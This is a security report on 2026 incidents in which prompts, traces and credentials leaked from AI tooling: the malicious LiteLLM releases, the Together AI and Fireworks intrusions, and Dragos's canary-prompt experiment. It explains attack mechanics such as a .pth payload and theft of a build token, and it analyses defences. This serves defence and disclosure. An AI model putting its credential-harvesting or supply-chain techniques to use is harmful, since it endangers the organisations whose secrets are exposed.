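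Another flaw in the same middleware let a request attach a file from the server's disk to a trace. GitLab notes that triggering this may not require a login, but opening the attachment requires read access to the LangSmith workspace. An outsider could therefore have completed the attack with a leaked key, but only if the key could read traces.

### How attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. They gained access through Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source security scanner.

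SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a powerful access token from Trivy's automated build system. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some access survived. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code, so projects that used an old label received the malware.

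LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in the automated system that tested and released its software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes how this exposed the token for publishing to PyPI. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the system downloaded the malicious one. All build steps shared one environment, which held the long-lived credentials for publishing releases, so Trivy could read the PyPI token even though it did not need it.

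Published accounts differ on how the malicious versions reached PyPI. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, wrote that LiteLLM's compromised build produced and published them, while LiteLLM found that the attackers had uploaded them directly. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the accounts cover different stages of the same attack. PyPI also describes a leaked token followed by the malicious uploads. The code in LiteLLM's public repository stayed clean, so a customer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong.

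### What the malicious versions collected

The attackers released version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, with malicious code in the gateway's server file. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if the program being started did not use LiteLLM.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that looked like LiteLLM's but belonged to the attackers. Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories of secrets and found a permanent back door and tools for spreading through a Kubernetes cluster.

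The Hacker News, citing an analysis by the security team Unit 42, reports that the environment variables included `OPENAI_API_KEY` and `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. Applications commonly keep their Langfuse or LangSmith keys in environment variables too, so the malware probably took many of those. A thief with a read-write key could have downloaded a company's traces from the platform. There appears to be no public report of this.

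Some companies could have installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because other packages depend on it. SOCRadar's examples include MLflow and Arize Phoenix, so a team could have installed the malware along with a tracing platform. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service and users of its official Docker image were safe. The Docker image pinned its dependencies to specific versions and didn't download the compromised packages.

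### How long the versions were available

LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, and most press reports repeat this figure. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. The first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the download records. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but at its estimate of about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, all versions combined would have been installed only about 68,000 times in 40 minutes.

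An operator who checked only the first 40 minutes would miss nearly three-quarters of the time before the quarantine. LiteLLM advises users to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) mentions a Google investigation that found an affected window of more than six hours.

A bug in the attackers' malware helped expose them. According to SOCRadar, the bug made the malware start so many processes that production machines ran out of memory, which led engineers to the LiteLLM package. The company FutureSearch says it made the first report to PyPI (*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, 2026).

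PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. Teams can avoid this with a lock file, which lists the exact version and a checksum of every package. They can also set their installer to ignore releases less than, for example, three days old, which would have kept both malicious versions out. A waiting period can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a vulnerability scanner that can let those fixes through.

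### The August 2026 estimate of affected organisations

In August 2026 CloudSEK estimated that the campaign had potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations. It based the estimate on about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured, which it obtained from confidential sources. It matched files to organisations using details such as build machine names and developers' email domains. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that its totals are not a count of victims, and a match doesn't show that anyone used the stolen credentials.

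Another security company, Hudson Rock, analysed a 153 GB archive of the stolen data. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the archive contained 433,909 files and that Hudson Rock linked 118,829 of them to 2,488 company domains. The similar totals support CloudSEK's count, but less strongly than two separate surveys would, because the two companies probably examined much the same files.

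Most of these organisations appear to have lost data through Trivy, before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations it examined in the dataset (95%) appeared there before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious Trivy. These dates contradict GitGuardian (2026), a company that detects leaked secrets, which linked all 2,488 organisations to "one 40-minute window".

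The remaining 103 organisations aren't a reliable count of LiteLLM's victims either. Some of them may have lost data through Trivy on the last day, and an organisation already exposed through Trivy could also have installed LiteLLM. Hudson Rock found many more files with working passwords but no company name, so their owners aren't included in any count.

The dataset shows that the attackers obtained provider keys. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026) counts 157 organisations with exposed OpenAI keys. The confirmed harm is narrower. The company Mercor said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it, and the EU's cybersecurity service concluded that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to take about 91.7 GB of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account. In July the FBI warned that the attackers were likely to use stolen credentials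 long after the theft.

### The October 2026 release

Attackers compromised LiteLLM's releases again on 21 October 2026, this time with the administrative key that the project had exposed in May and never revoked. The malicious version, 1.107.0, also went to the public Docker registries. Operators who were safe in March because they used the official image could receive the malware if they downloaded the image labelled `latest` that day. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) state that customers using the private enterprise release were not affected.

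The October malware was also better suited to attacking a gateway. GitGuardian cites a Microsoft analysis that found the malware queried LiteLLM's database, where the gateway stores provider keys. Moving those keys from environment variables into the database would not have protected them.

GitGuardian warns operators not to use Python or its package installer, pip, to check a machine for this malware, because starting Python also starts the malware. In March, LiteLLM told users to check their version with `pip show litellm`, which would have run the malicious code again on a machine with version 1.82.8.

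## Prompt copies stolen from Together AI and Fireworks in 2026

An application that sends traces to an observability platform also sends each prompt to whoever runs the model. Together AI and Fireworks AI run models for other companies. They are not observability vendors, but they and some of their customers kept copies of prompts for testing and analysis. The people who wrote those prompts had no more control over the copies than a company has over traces stored by a vendor.

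### Together AI's test samples

On 21 November 2026 Together AI disclosed that an outsider had downloaded customers' prompts. According to its *Security event* (2026), they were a subset of the prompts sent in June and July to its serverless inference service, which runs models on machines that Together AI manages. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) gives more detail from the company's notice. The prompts came from requests to three models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mostly on 24 June and on 4, 8 and 14 July. Together AI had collected them as samples for testing and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models and datasets.

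The leak began in a different place. An AI coding agent was working on xorl, one of Together AI's public code repositories, and committed a credential that opened the private one. The company's automated scanning detected the credential and the company reverted the commit, but an outsider had already copied it. (Reverting a commit normally leaves the old version, with the credential, in the repository's public history.)

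The intruder downloaded the samples, searched them for credentials to other services and tested whether those credentials worked. Five of the credentials were *canary credentials*, worthless ones planted so that any use reveals that someone has read the surrounding text. The security company Dragos had sent them to AI services as an experiment.

A thief has good reason to search stored AI data for credentials. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face. The owners of those datasets chose to publish them, but nobody had prepared Together AI's samples for publication, so there was less reason to expect that anyone had removed credentials from them.

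When Together AI published the notice, it was still reviewing whether the intruder had found any real credentials and whether the samples contained sensitive personal information or other customer data. It promised to contact affected customers directly. It had no reason to believe that the intruder had shared the samples, and understood that they no longer existed, though customers can't check that every copy is gone.

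The company also announced four changes, one of which concerns *zero data retention* (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing a request.

| Change at Together AI | Likely effect on a similar leak |
|---|---|
| Credentials that are short-lived or open only what they need to, and access without keys where possible | A leaked credential might expire before anyone used it, or open less |
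| A credential check on every pull request (a proposed change to the code) | The check would keep the credential out of the main code, but a pull request to a public repository is already public |
| ZDR by default for new accounts | There should be fewer prompts to sample, but existing customers may have to turn the setting on |
| New rules for development with AI coding agents | This depends on the rules, for example on whether an agent can read credentials at all |

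The new credentials are probably the most useful of these, because they limit the damage whether a person or an agent makes the mistake. The list doesn't include a deadline for deleting test samples. A deadline would leave less to steal if another credential leaked.

Together AI said it had collected the samples with authorisation. This could mean that its customer agreements allowed the collection, or only that someone inside the company had approved it. If the agreements allowed it, a customer who read them closely could have learned that samples were collected, but not where they were kept.

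### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). On 6 October 2026 it discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. According to the company's first bulletin, as summarised in David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), the intruder had reached environment variables used in evaluation jobs, including API keys and tokens that a limited number of customers had stored there. So far, the incident resembled the one at Braintrust. Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

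On 23 October, an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had its own security incident. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), citing the company's updated notice, reports that the next day an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised workload there, which exposed more customer data. According to Claims Journal, a person familiar with the matter said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

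In its updated notice of 9 November, Fireworks also revised its account of the October credentials. Its investigators had found that the intruder reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. A customer who relied on the first bulletin would have replaced its keys but would have had no reason to check what text its datasets contained.

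Fireworks has not said how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials. It links that intrusion to a criminal group that resells stolen access to models, but according to Claims Journal it did not say who was responsible for the later intrusion. Prompts may be a by-product for such a group. Greig cites Google investigators who saw theft of model access cost victims more than $100,000 in a single day, so a working provider key is probably worth more to these thieves than most conversations.

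Fireworks also stressed that ZDR is the default for its inference service, and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs from live traffic. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the notice, reports this alongside the loss of parts of customers' datasets. These can both be true because ZDR applies to requests that the provider can discard after answering. But a customer can also upload a file of 10,000 prompts to be run as a batch, and the provider has to store that file at least until the job ends. A dataset may therefore contain the kind of text that the customer believes ZDR has kept out of storage.

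Fireworks temporarily disabled self-service dataset uploads and downloads for batch inference and some kinds of training, apparently because it had recognised datasets as a weak point.

### Notion's AI chats

One of the affected customers was Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents and offers an AI assistant. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, inside its product. It also used Fireworks to classify chats for Insights, a feature that helps customers understand how they use AI.

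The intruders obtained chat transcripts used for Insights from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. For the vast majority of those workspaces, the chats had no labels identifying their author or workspace. The transcripts also left out the results of tool calls, which limited the exposure. Without the order lookup, for example, a transcript of the furniture shop's support chat would contain the customer's address only if she had typed it or the model had repeated it.

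Notion calls these chats "unattributable", but adds that the term doesn't cover what the transcripts contain. A request to draft a letter from a finance director, for example, may name the company. Notion could still tell which workspaces were affected and let their users retrieve the exposed text, probably by comparing the transcripts with its own records. A thief without those records couldn't make that comparison.

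The scope of the theft became clear only gradually:

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of its data, which Notion found to be synthetic test data |
| 3 | By morning, Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 | Notion deleted all its data in the Fireworks system |
| 6 | Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data |
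| 8 | Fireworks confirmed the final dataset and gave it to Notion |
| 9 | Notion contacted affected customers |

Notion acted quickly at each step, but if the intruders took the transcripts on 24 October, its customers didn't find out until 16 days later. Notion advised them to treat the text as exposed and replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat. A thief who searched the transcripts as Together AI's intruder did would have had more than two weeks to try those credentials before customers were warned.

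### The path of one prompt

Suppose an employee of the furniture shop pasted the courier's access token into Notion AI and asked for help writing a setup guide. If that chat was among the stolen transcripts, the token would have passed through the following places.

| Where the token was | Why it was there | Who could have known of this copy |
|---|---|---|
| The chat in the shop's workspace | The employee pasted it | The employee |
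| A set of transcripts for Insights | Notion wanted to classify chats | Notion; the shop, if Notion's documents explained how Insights worked |
| Fireworks' systems | Fireworks ran the classification | Notion and Fireworks; the shop, if Notion's list of vendors named Fireworks and its purpose |
| The place where the intruder found it | Unclear; perhaps a stored job file, perhaps a copy on a development machine | Fireworks; Notion only if Fireworks told it |
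| The intruder's computer | Theft | The intruder, until Fireworks investigated |

Notion didn't identify in its notice which system the intruders took the transcripts from. If it was one of the development machines, the shop's token was at a cloud provider that worked for Fireworks, which worked for Notion, and the shop had a contract only with Notion.

The employee might reasonably have thought the chat ended when the answer appeared. Copying the text for Insights was a separate use, and a ZDR agreement with the company whose model wrote the answer would not necessarily have covered that use, particularly if that company wasn't Fireworks.

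Even Fireworks needed time to work out which copies it had lost. It warned Notion about test data four days before it mentioned possible customer data, although both were apparently in its systems. A company can't reliably delete a customer's text if it can't quickly list the copies it holds.

Notion deleted data on 4 November. Four days later, Fireworks was still able to give Notion the affected dataset, so at least one copy had survived outside the data that Notion deleted. Fireworks may have had a good reason to keep it, since investigators need to preserve evidence.

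### The traces Cursor shared with Fireworks

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, suffered a more damaging theft, this time of actual traces. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the company had given Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket of coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025. Cursor's terms allowed it to train models on these traces because the users had not turned on Privacy Mode. The traces stayed in Cursor's own storage, but Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker copied them.

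A few of the traces contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used these to access some of the online services used by Cursor's staff, and found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials there. The attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache from which Cursor served extensions to users. The tampered copy was available for about 11 hours on 29 October, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

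The traces belonged to fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users, and fewer than 0.01% of its customers had API credentials in them. These percentages measure how many people lost data directly, but they understate the danger because the attacker needed only a few working credentials to get from old traces to software that people were installing.

Cursor found the intrusion through its own monitoring and could deactivate the key it controlled. It couldn't have monitored a copy on Fireworks' machines in the same way. The key was still a weak point because someone other than Fireworks could use it. Cursor has since extended network restrictions on its service providers so that, where possible, a stolen credential doesn't work outside its intended location.

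According to David, Uber also traced a theft of drivers' licence data to credentials it had given Fireworks. The attacker was using the vendor's valid credentials, so Uber's alerts did not go off. He cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the Uber, Cursor and Notion incidents.

### What customers could have tested

Companies could have run ordinary security tests on the parts they controlled, without permission to examine Fireworks. Cursor could have tried the vendor's key from an unapproved network, listed everything the key opened, and searched the bucket for credentials before sharing it. Uber could have used the vendor's login from an unfamiliar address to see whether an alert went off.

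Before sending its transcripts, Notion could have searched them for passwords and keys. It could also have listed the datasets in its Fireworks account, uploaded a marked test file, deleted it and tried to download it again. A failed download would have shown that deletion worked from Notion's side of the service, but not that Fireworks had removed the file from backups or development machines.

The furniture shop could have tested much less. It could have planted a canary credential in a Notion AI chat, and a thief who tried it would have revealed that the text had leaked. But an unused credential would have proved little, because a thief might not have reached that chat or might have ignored the credential. The shop had no right to search Notion's storage for extra copies, let alone Fireworks'. Similarly, a Together AI customer could check whether ZDR was on for its own account, but no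 test of its application would have found a private Hugging Face repository.

Customers had to rely on documents to learn about copies they couldn't reach. A useful contract would have listed every purpose for which the vendor could keep prompts after answering them, including testing and analysis. It would also have stated whether ZDR covered uploaded datasets and whether customer text could be put on development machines. Such terms don't prove that a vendor follows them, but they would have given a Together AI customer grounds to ask where the company kept its test samples.

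A vendor list could have revealed the companies further along the chain, such as Fireworks behind Notion, Hugging Face behind Together AI, and the cloud provider behind Fireworks. Sometimes the company running the model is also not the one a customer expects. Faisal notes that, on the day of Together AI's disclosure, the model host Novita confirmed that it had forwarded some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service, so customers who chose Novita to keep their prompts away from MiniMax could have had them sent there anyway.

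But a list of companies has to give the type of data each one holds and the purpose. Together AI could have named Hugging Face as the place where it stored models, for example, and a customer would still not have guessed that prompts were there too.

Only a deletion record could have shown what happened to a particular copy. For Notion's transcripts, the record would have had to list the dataset, every system that had held it, the date each copy was deleted, and any copy Fireworks kept as evidence. Fireworks could have produced such a record only if it had tracked the copies from the start.

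## The Dragos experiment with two million planted credentials

The five canary credentials in Together AI's stolen test samples belonged to a larger experiment. From July to November 2026, HD Moore and his team at Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that appeared nowhere else, so anyone who used one had read that prompt or a copy of it. Moore is Dragos's chief research officer and created Metasploit, a well-known tool for testing systems' security by breaking into them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reported breaches at three providers, prompt theft, and ignored ZDR settings.

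### One secret for each prompt

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the secrets included AWS access keys, web links, references to private code repositories and passwords for SSH, a standard way to log in to a remote server. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts in which Dragos had turned on full logging. Dragos could see in the logs what a thief who tried a key was looking for.

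Dragos sent each credential in only one prompt, to one provider. When somebody tried a credential, Dragos could look up the prompt that had carried it, along with the model, router and privacy setting for that request. For example, if Dragos sent the same question to two providers with a different credential in each copy, and someone later tried only the first credential, the leak was probably on the first provider's side.

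A canary credential can reveal a theft without the vendor's help, whereas Notion's customers had to wait for their vendor to tell them about one. None of the three breached providers knew about the intrusion until Dragos told them.

Because an unused canary doesn't prove that nobody read the prompt, the three breaches are a minimum for the services that Dragos tested.

A login with a stolen key is stronger evidence of misuse than an opened link. Programs may open links automatically, for example to check them for malware, and anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that Dragos saw large US providers return to fetch links after a request. An opened link shows that some system extracted the address from the prompt, but the purpose could be harmless. A security scanner might also check whether a key works, but it wouldn't try to create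 new users in the account.

### How Dragos traced the routes

Identifying who leaked a prompt is harder when several companies handle it. A router such as OpenRouter offers models from many providers through one API and forwards each request to one of them. That provider may forward it again, and every company on the route can see the whole prompt and the reply.

Moore compared his method to traceroute, a standard tool that lists the machines a message passes through on a network. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that each request included the address of an image on a server Dragos controlled. Any system that downloaded the image revealed its network address and the time of the download. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests to trigger error messages. Each router wrapped the error it received from the next company in a message of its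 own, and the nested messages revealed the chain of companies.

Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify. These systems could be ordinary relays or content filters on rented machines, but customers can't check the privacy policy of an unknown operator. The true number may be higher, because this method can't detect a system that neither downloads the image nor changes the error message.

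### Theft at three hosting providers

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three companies that host models. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests, because these were passing through the same systems (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

In the largest theft, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. These requests, which contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, were only about 0.01% of the two million prompts in the experiment. The risk depended on which provider received a prompt and when, so this percentage doesn't apply to every prompt. A customer may have lost everything they sent to that provider during those windows and nothing they sent a week earlier. Because the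 windows were so short, a brief test could easily have missed the theft.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they first arrived at the provider. KBY Technologies considers this the most important detail for customers, because the attacker would then have had the text before any retention setting took effect. The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. An intruder reading a log of all incoming requests, including failed ones, would have left the same pattern. A shorter retention period might then have helped, but not if the intruder was reading the log as the provider wrote it.

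The other two providers lost some requests that Dragos had marked for ZDR. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

One attacker seems to have broken into two of the three providers. Somebody used secrets from both together, almost immediately, from a single rented server. Someone who bought two batches of stolen keys could also have done this, but a sale would normally take longer.

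Dragos hasn't named the three breached providers. Together AI may be one of them, since its intruder tried Dragos's credentials, but neither company appears to have confirmed it. The three breaches also can't be used to estimate how common such breaches are, because Dragos chose widely used services rather than a random sample of providers. Popular hosts may attract more attackers, or smaller hosts with weaker security may have problems nobody has tested for.

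### What the thieves did with the keys

The thieves tested some keys within hours. They listed the account's file storage, then searched the AWS services where companies keep passwords and settings. They also tried to switch on AI models in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from several developers, and to create separate Bedrock keys. Finally, they tried to add new users, which would have let them back in after the owner cancelled the stolen key.

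The planted keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS in total. If most of those requests used the couple of hundred keys from late October, the thieves made roughly a hundred or more requests per key, so they were almost certainly using scripts.

The same attacker returned on 1 November with ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing tool, but used it only to check that the keys still worked. A company that sees no misuse in the first few days after a leak therefore can't assume the thief has lost interest.

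The attempts on Bedrock suggest that the motive was LLM-jacking, or running models at someone else's expense. Okta, which sells login software, described three recent cases in which AI theft cost one organisation nearly $1 million, another $600,000 in AI credits, and a software architect $25,000.

In a separate experiment that summer, thieves acted even faster. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers with settings files that appeared to contain AWS credentials. Over six days, six machines rented from Google's cloud took 53 of these canary credentials and tried each one on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds. A program can quickly find keys in a settings file because they are on predictable lines. A thief who copies prompts has to search through a lot of ordinary text first, which may explain part of the difference between seconds and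 hours.

The experiment is the best direct evidence so far of what stolen prompts are worth to thieves, but it covers only the credentials in them. Reading other stolen text, such as an acquisition memo, triggers no alert, so Dragos couldn't tell whether the thieves sold the rest of the text, kept it or threw it away.

### Marketplace sellers who switched on logging

Some people read prompts without breaking into anything. On an open inference marketplace, anyone can offer access to a model, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that some sellers undercut the others, turned on request logging and collected their customers' prompts.

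The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. They opened the planted links and guessed at login pages by hand. One person in France, using a Mac on home broadband, took the passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to the matching servers as the administrator. This is far less organised than the theft in late October, but a customer whose prompt contains a real password would be at risk in both cases.

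The seller's log is effectively a trace store that the customer doesn't know exists. The seller needs no special skill to turn it on, because LiteLLM and similar gateways include request logging for debugging.

Dragos also found a router that was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, so avoiding the marketplace didn't always keep a customer's traffic out of it. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped. Dragos didn't name the router or the marketplace, and hasn't said that OpenRouter was involved with either.

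### Links opened by a Chinese lab's systems

Between July and October, the systems of a Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models. The share was about two-thirds for requests that Dragos had marked as "no data collection" or ZDR, so these settings gave no visible protection. The higher share doesn't mean that the lab singled out private requests, because the marked prompts may have travelled by different routes.

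Choosing an American host didn't reliably help either. When Dragos sent prompts to US companies that resell the lab's models, the same system opened the links.

Moore's post did not name the lab. Reuters reported on 26 November that it was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). By 22 November, OpenRouter had already emailed users to warn that a third party might have read the prompts and outputs they exchanged with MiniMax's models, as 송 (2026) reported in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. In the test behind that warning, someone or something opened the links 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them, and must have kept the addresses until then.

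Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of its prompts, somebody posted the link from it in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy.

KBY Technologies infers from this that the full prompt was stored, but a stored copy of the link would have been enough. The chat may have been part of an investigation into Dragos's report, with an employee searching a log for the eight characters and sharing the result with colleagues. That would be a reasonable response, but it would also mean that part of a customer's prompt was still on file more than three weeks later.

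### The replies from OpenRouter and MiniMax

OpenRouter responded publicly on 22 November with *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), which announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Some of these endpoints belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, but OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution, so 125 is not the number of endpoints caught storing prompts.

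OpenRouter also notified customers who might be affected. It is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continually, and is checking whether providers forward requests to other companies. An endpoint that lost its ZDR status has to pass validation to get it back.

The company stressed that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter. This fits the late-October theft, in which all the stolen keys had gone to one provider. An intruder inside the router would probably have taken prompts bound for many providers. Still, the company's statement describes Dragos's results, not those of a separate audit.

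As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not said which three providers it removed. They may not be the three that Dragos found breached, since OpenRouter might also have dropped a company for forwarding or storing prompts. OpenRouter's notice links to statements from Novita, Phala and Together AI. *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (杨, 2026) reports that the list also included Atlas Cloud by 23 November. Other affected providers had published nothing. Customers who bought directly from one of those providers, and so weren't on OpenRouter's mailing list, might never have heard about the problem.

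According to anoni.net, MiniMax replied on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some of the requests other companies forwarded to it, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. These requests included ones that OpenRouter had identified as zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax has turned this off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone had disclosed prompts or replies to third parties.

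A link scanner is a believable explanation because companies check links for malware and fraud, and an automated system would open large numbers of them without anyone wanting to read a particular prompt. It doesn't explain the six devices that opened a link from a chat, although an investigation might. MiniMax may also have routes that it hasn't confirmed, and outsiders can no longer examine the logged links because the company has deleted them.

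The purpose also matters less to a customer than to MiniMax. MiniMax said it had recorded only links and network addresses, but many services let people share a private document through a link that anyone who has it can open without logging in. If an employee of the furniture shop pasted such a link to a supplier's price list into a prompt, a scanner that opened the link could download the price list, and so could anyone who later read the security log.

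Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, gave its customers more cautious advice. It told anyone who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash on its platform to assume that every secret they had sent to those models was exposed, and to check their prompts and outputs for keys, passwords and private links. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reported this advice alongside the Reuters story. Customers should follow it, because replacing a key takes little effort and they can't verify what MiniMax kept.

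These replies also support some of the study's findings independently of Dragos, which sells threat detection, incident response and security testing and so benefits when companies worry about their suppliers. MiniMax confirmed that its systems had opened links from ZDR requests, Together AI confirmed that an intruder had tried planted credentials, and OpenRouter dropped three suppliers after its own investigation. The largest theft is less certain because the evidence for it appears to come from Dragos alone, and outsiders can't check it while the provider remains unnamed.

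### How prompts marked for ZDR still leaked

An OpenRouter customer can set `provider.zdr` to true, and OpenRouter then sends the request only to endpoints with zero data retention (ZDR) status. The setting doesn't delete anything itself, and before November, ZDR status depended heavily on what each provider had promised. The `provider.data_collection` setting defaults to "allow", which includes providers that may store data. Customers who only turn off training in their account settings avoid providers that train on prompts, but their requests can still go to providers that store prompts.

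The three findings are different kinds of failure, and only one of them clearly involves a provider ignoring the setting.

| Who read the prompts | Did they read requests marked as private? | Did the provider break a ZDR promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders at three hosting providers | Yes, at two of them | Not necessarily, because an intruder can copy a request while the provider is processing it |
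| Marketplace sellers | Dragos appears to have given no figure | The seller may never have made one |
| The Chinese lab's systems | Yes, about two-thirds of them | Yes, at least for the links, which MiniMax says it stored |

A provider that keeps its ZDR promise can still lose prompts to an intruder, but far fewer. Someone who copies live traffic gets only the requests that arrive while they have access. If the provider also stores six months of prompts, the intruder can take those on the first day. ZDR is therefore still useful despite the thefts from ZDR requests, though those thefts show that customers need a way to check whether the provider follows it.

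### Prompts at a provider and prompts in a trace store

Dragos tested companies that run models and planted nothing in Langfuse, LangSmith or any other observability platform, so its results don't indicate how often intruders get into trace stores. The results do suggest that an intruder who got in would try any keys in the traces, as the attacker who copied Cursor's traces did.

Real prompts would give a thief fewer credentials than Dragos's did, because every Dragos prompt contained planted ones. Most of the furniture shop's customers ask about tables and never paste a password. A trace store's volume makes up for this, since it may hold a year of conversations in a database built for searching.

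A trace can also hold secrets that never reach a model provider. For example, the furniture shop's courier token is in the trace but not in the prompt, so an attacker reading requests as they arrive at the provider would not see it.

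## What redaction, short retention and narrower keys prevent

A company can control which text goes into its traces, how long that text stays there, and what a stolen key can access, even though it can't rule out a break-in at its tracing vendor or a flaw in its own installation.

### Where to filter the text

*Redaction* means removing or masking sensitive text in a trace, ideally before anyone stores it. A company can do this in the application's tracing library, in a collector or in the platform. The later this happens, the more systems have already received the original text.

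A filter in the library keeps the raw text inside the application. LangChain's *Prevent logging of sensitive data in traces* describes two settings that hide all inputs and outputs, and filters that replace only chosen patterns. Each filter belongs to one LangSmith client object, so in LangChain's example, a second model call made without that client logs the full text. A filter on a single function overrides the client's general hiding functions, so a developer who adds one to shorten a long output could accidentally switch off redaction for that function.

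In June 2026, Langfuse added a new library filter that also covers spans from other companies' tracing libraries. According to Langfuse's *Masking sensitive LLM data*, if the filter hits an error, the library drops the whole batch of spans instead of sending it unfiltered. The filter changes only the copy sent to Langfuse, so if the application also sends its spans to Datadog, Datadog receives the raw text.

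A collector can apply one set of redaction rules to many applications, but the raw text has already left those applications when the rules run. OpenTelemetry's *Redaction Processor* (2026) can delete every field that isn't on a list of allowed fields, so a field the operator forgets to list is dropped from the trace instead of leaking. The processor can also mask text that matches blocked patterns, but anything the patterns miss gets through. A prompt is usually one large field, so the operator has to delete it entirely or rely on the patterns.

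The sample collector settings in LangChain's *Redact sensitive data with the OpenTelemetry Gateway architecture* are looser. They blank only two fields, `gen_ai.prompt` and `gen_ai.completion`, so text that a library records under another name passes through. They also make the collector ignore errors, so it forwards the span even if a rule fails.

Langfuse's *Data Masking* describes redaction in the platform, an option for self-hosters with an Enterprise licence. Langfuse first writes the raw trace to blob storage, then sends it to a masking service that the operator runs. If the service fails or takes longer than half a second, Langfuse by default stores the trace unmasked. Traces that arrive through an older ingestion address skip the service.

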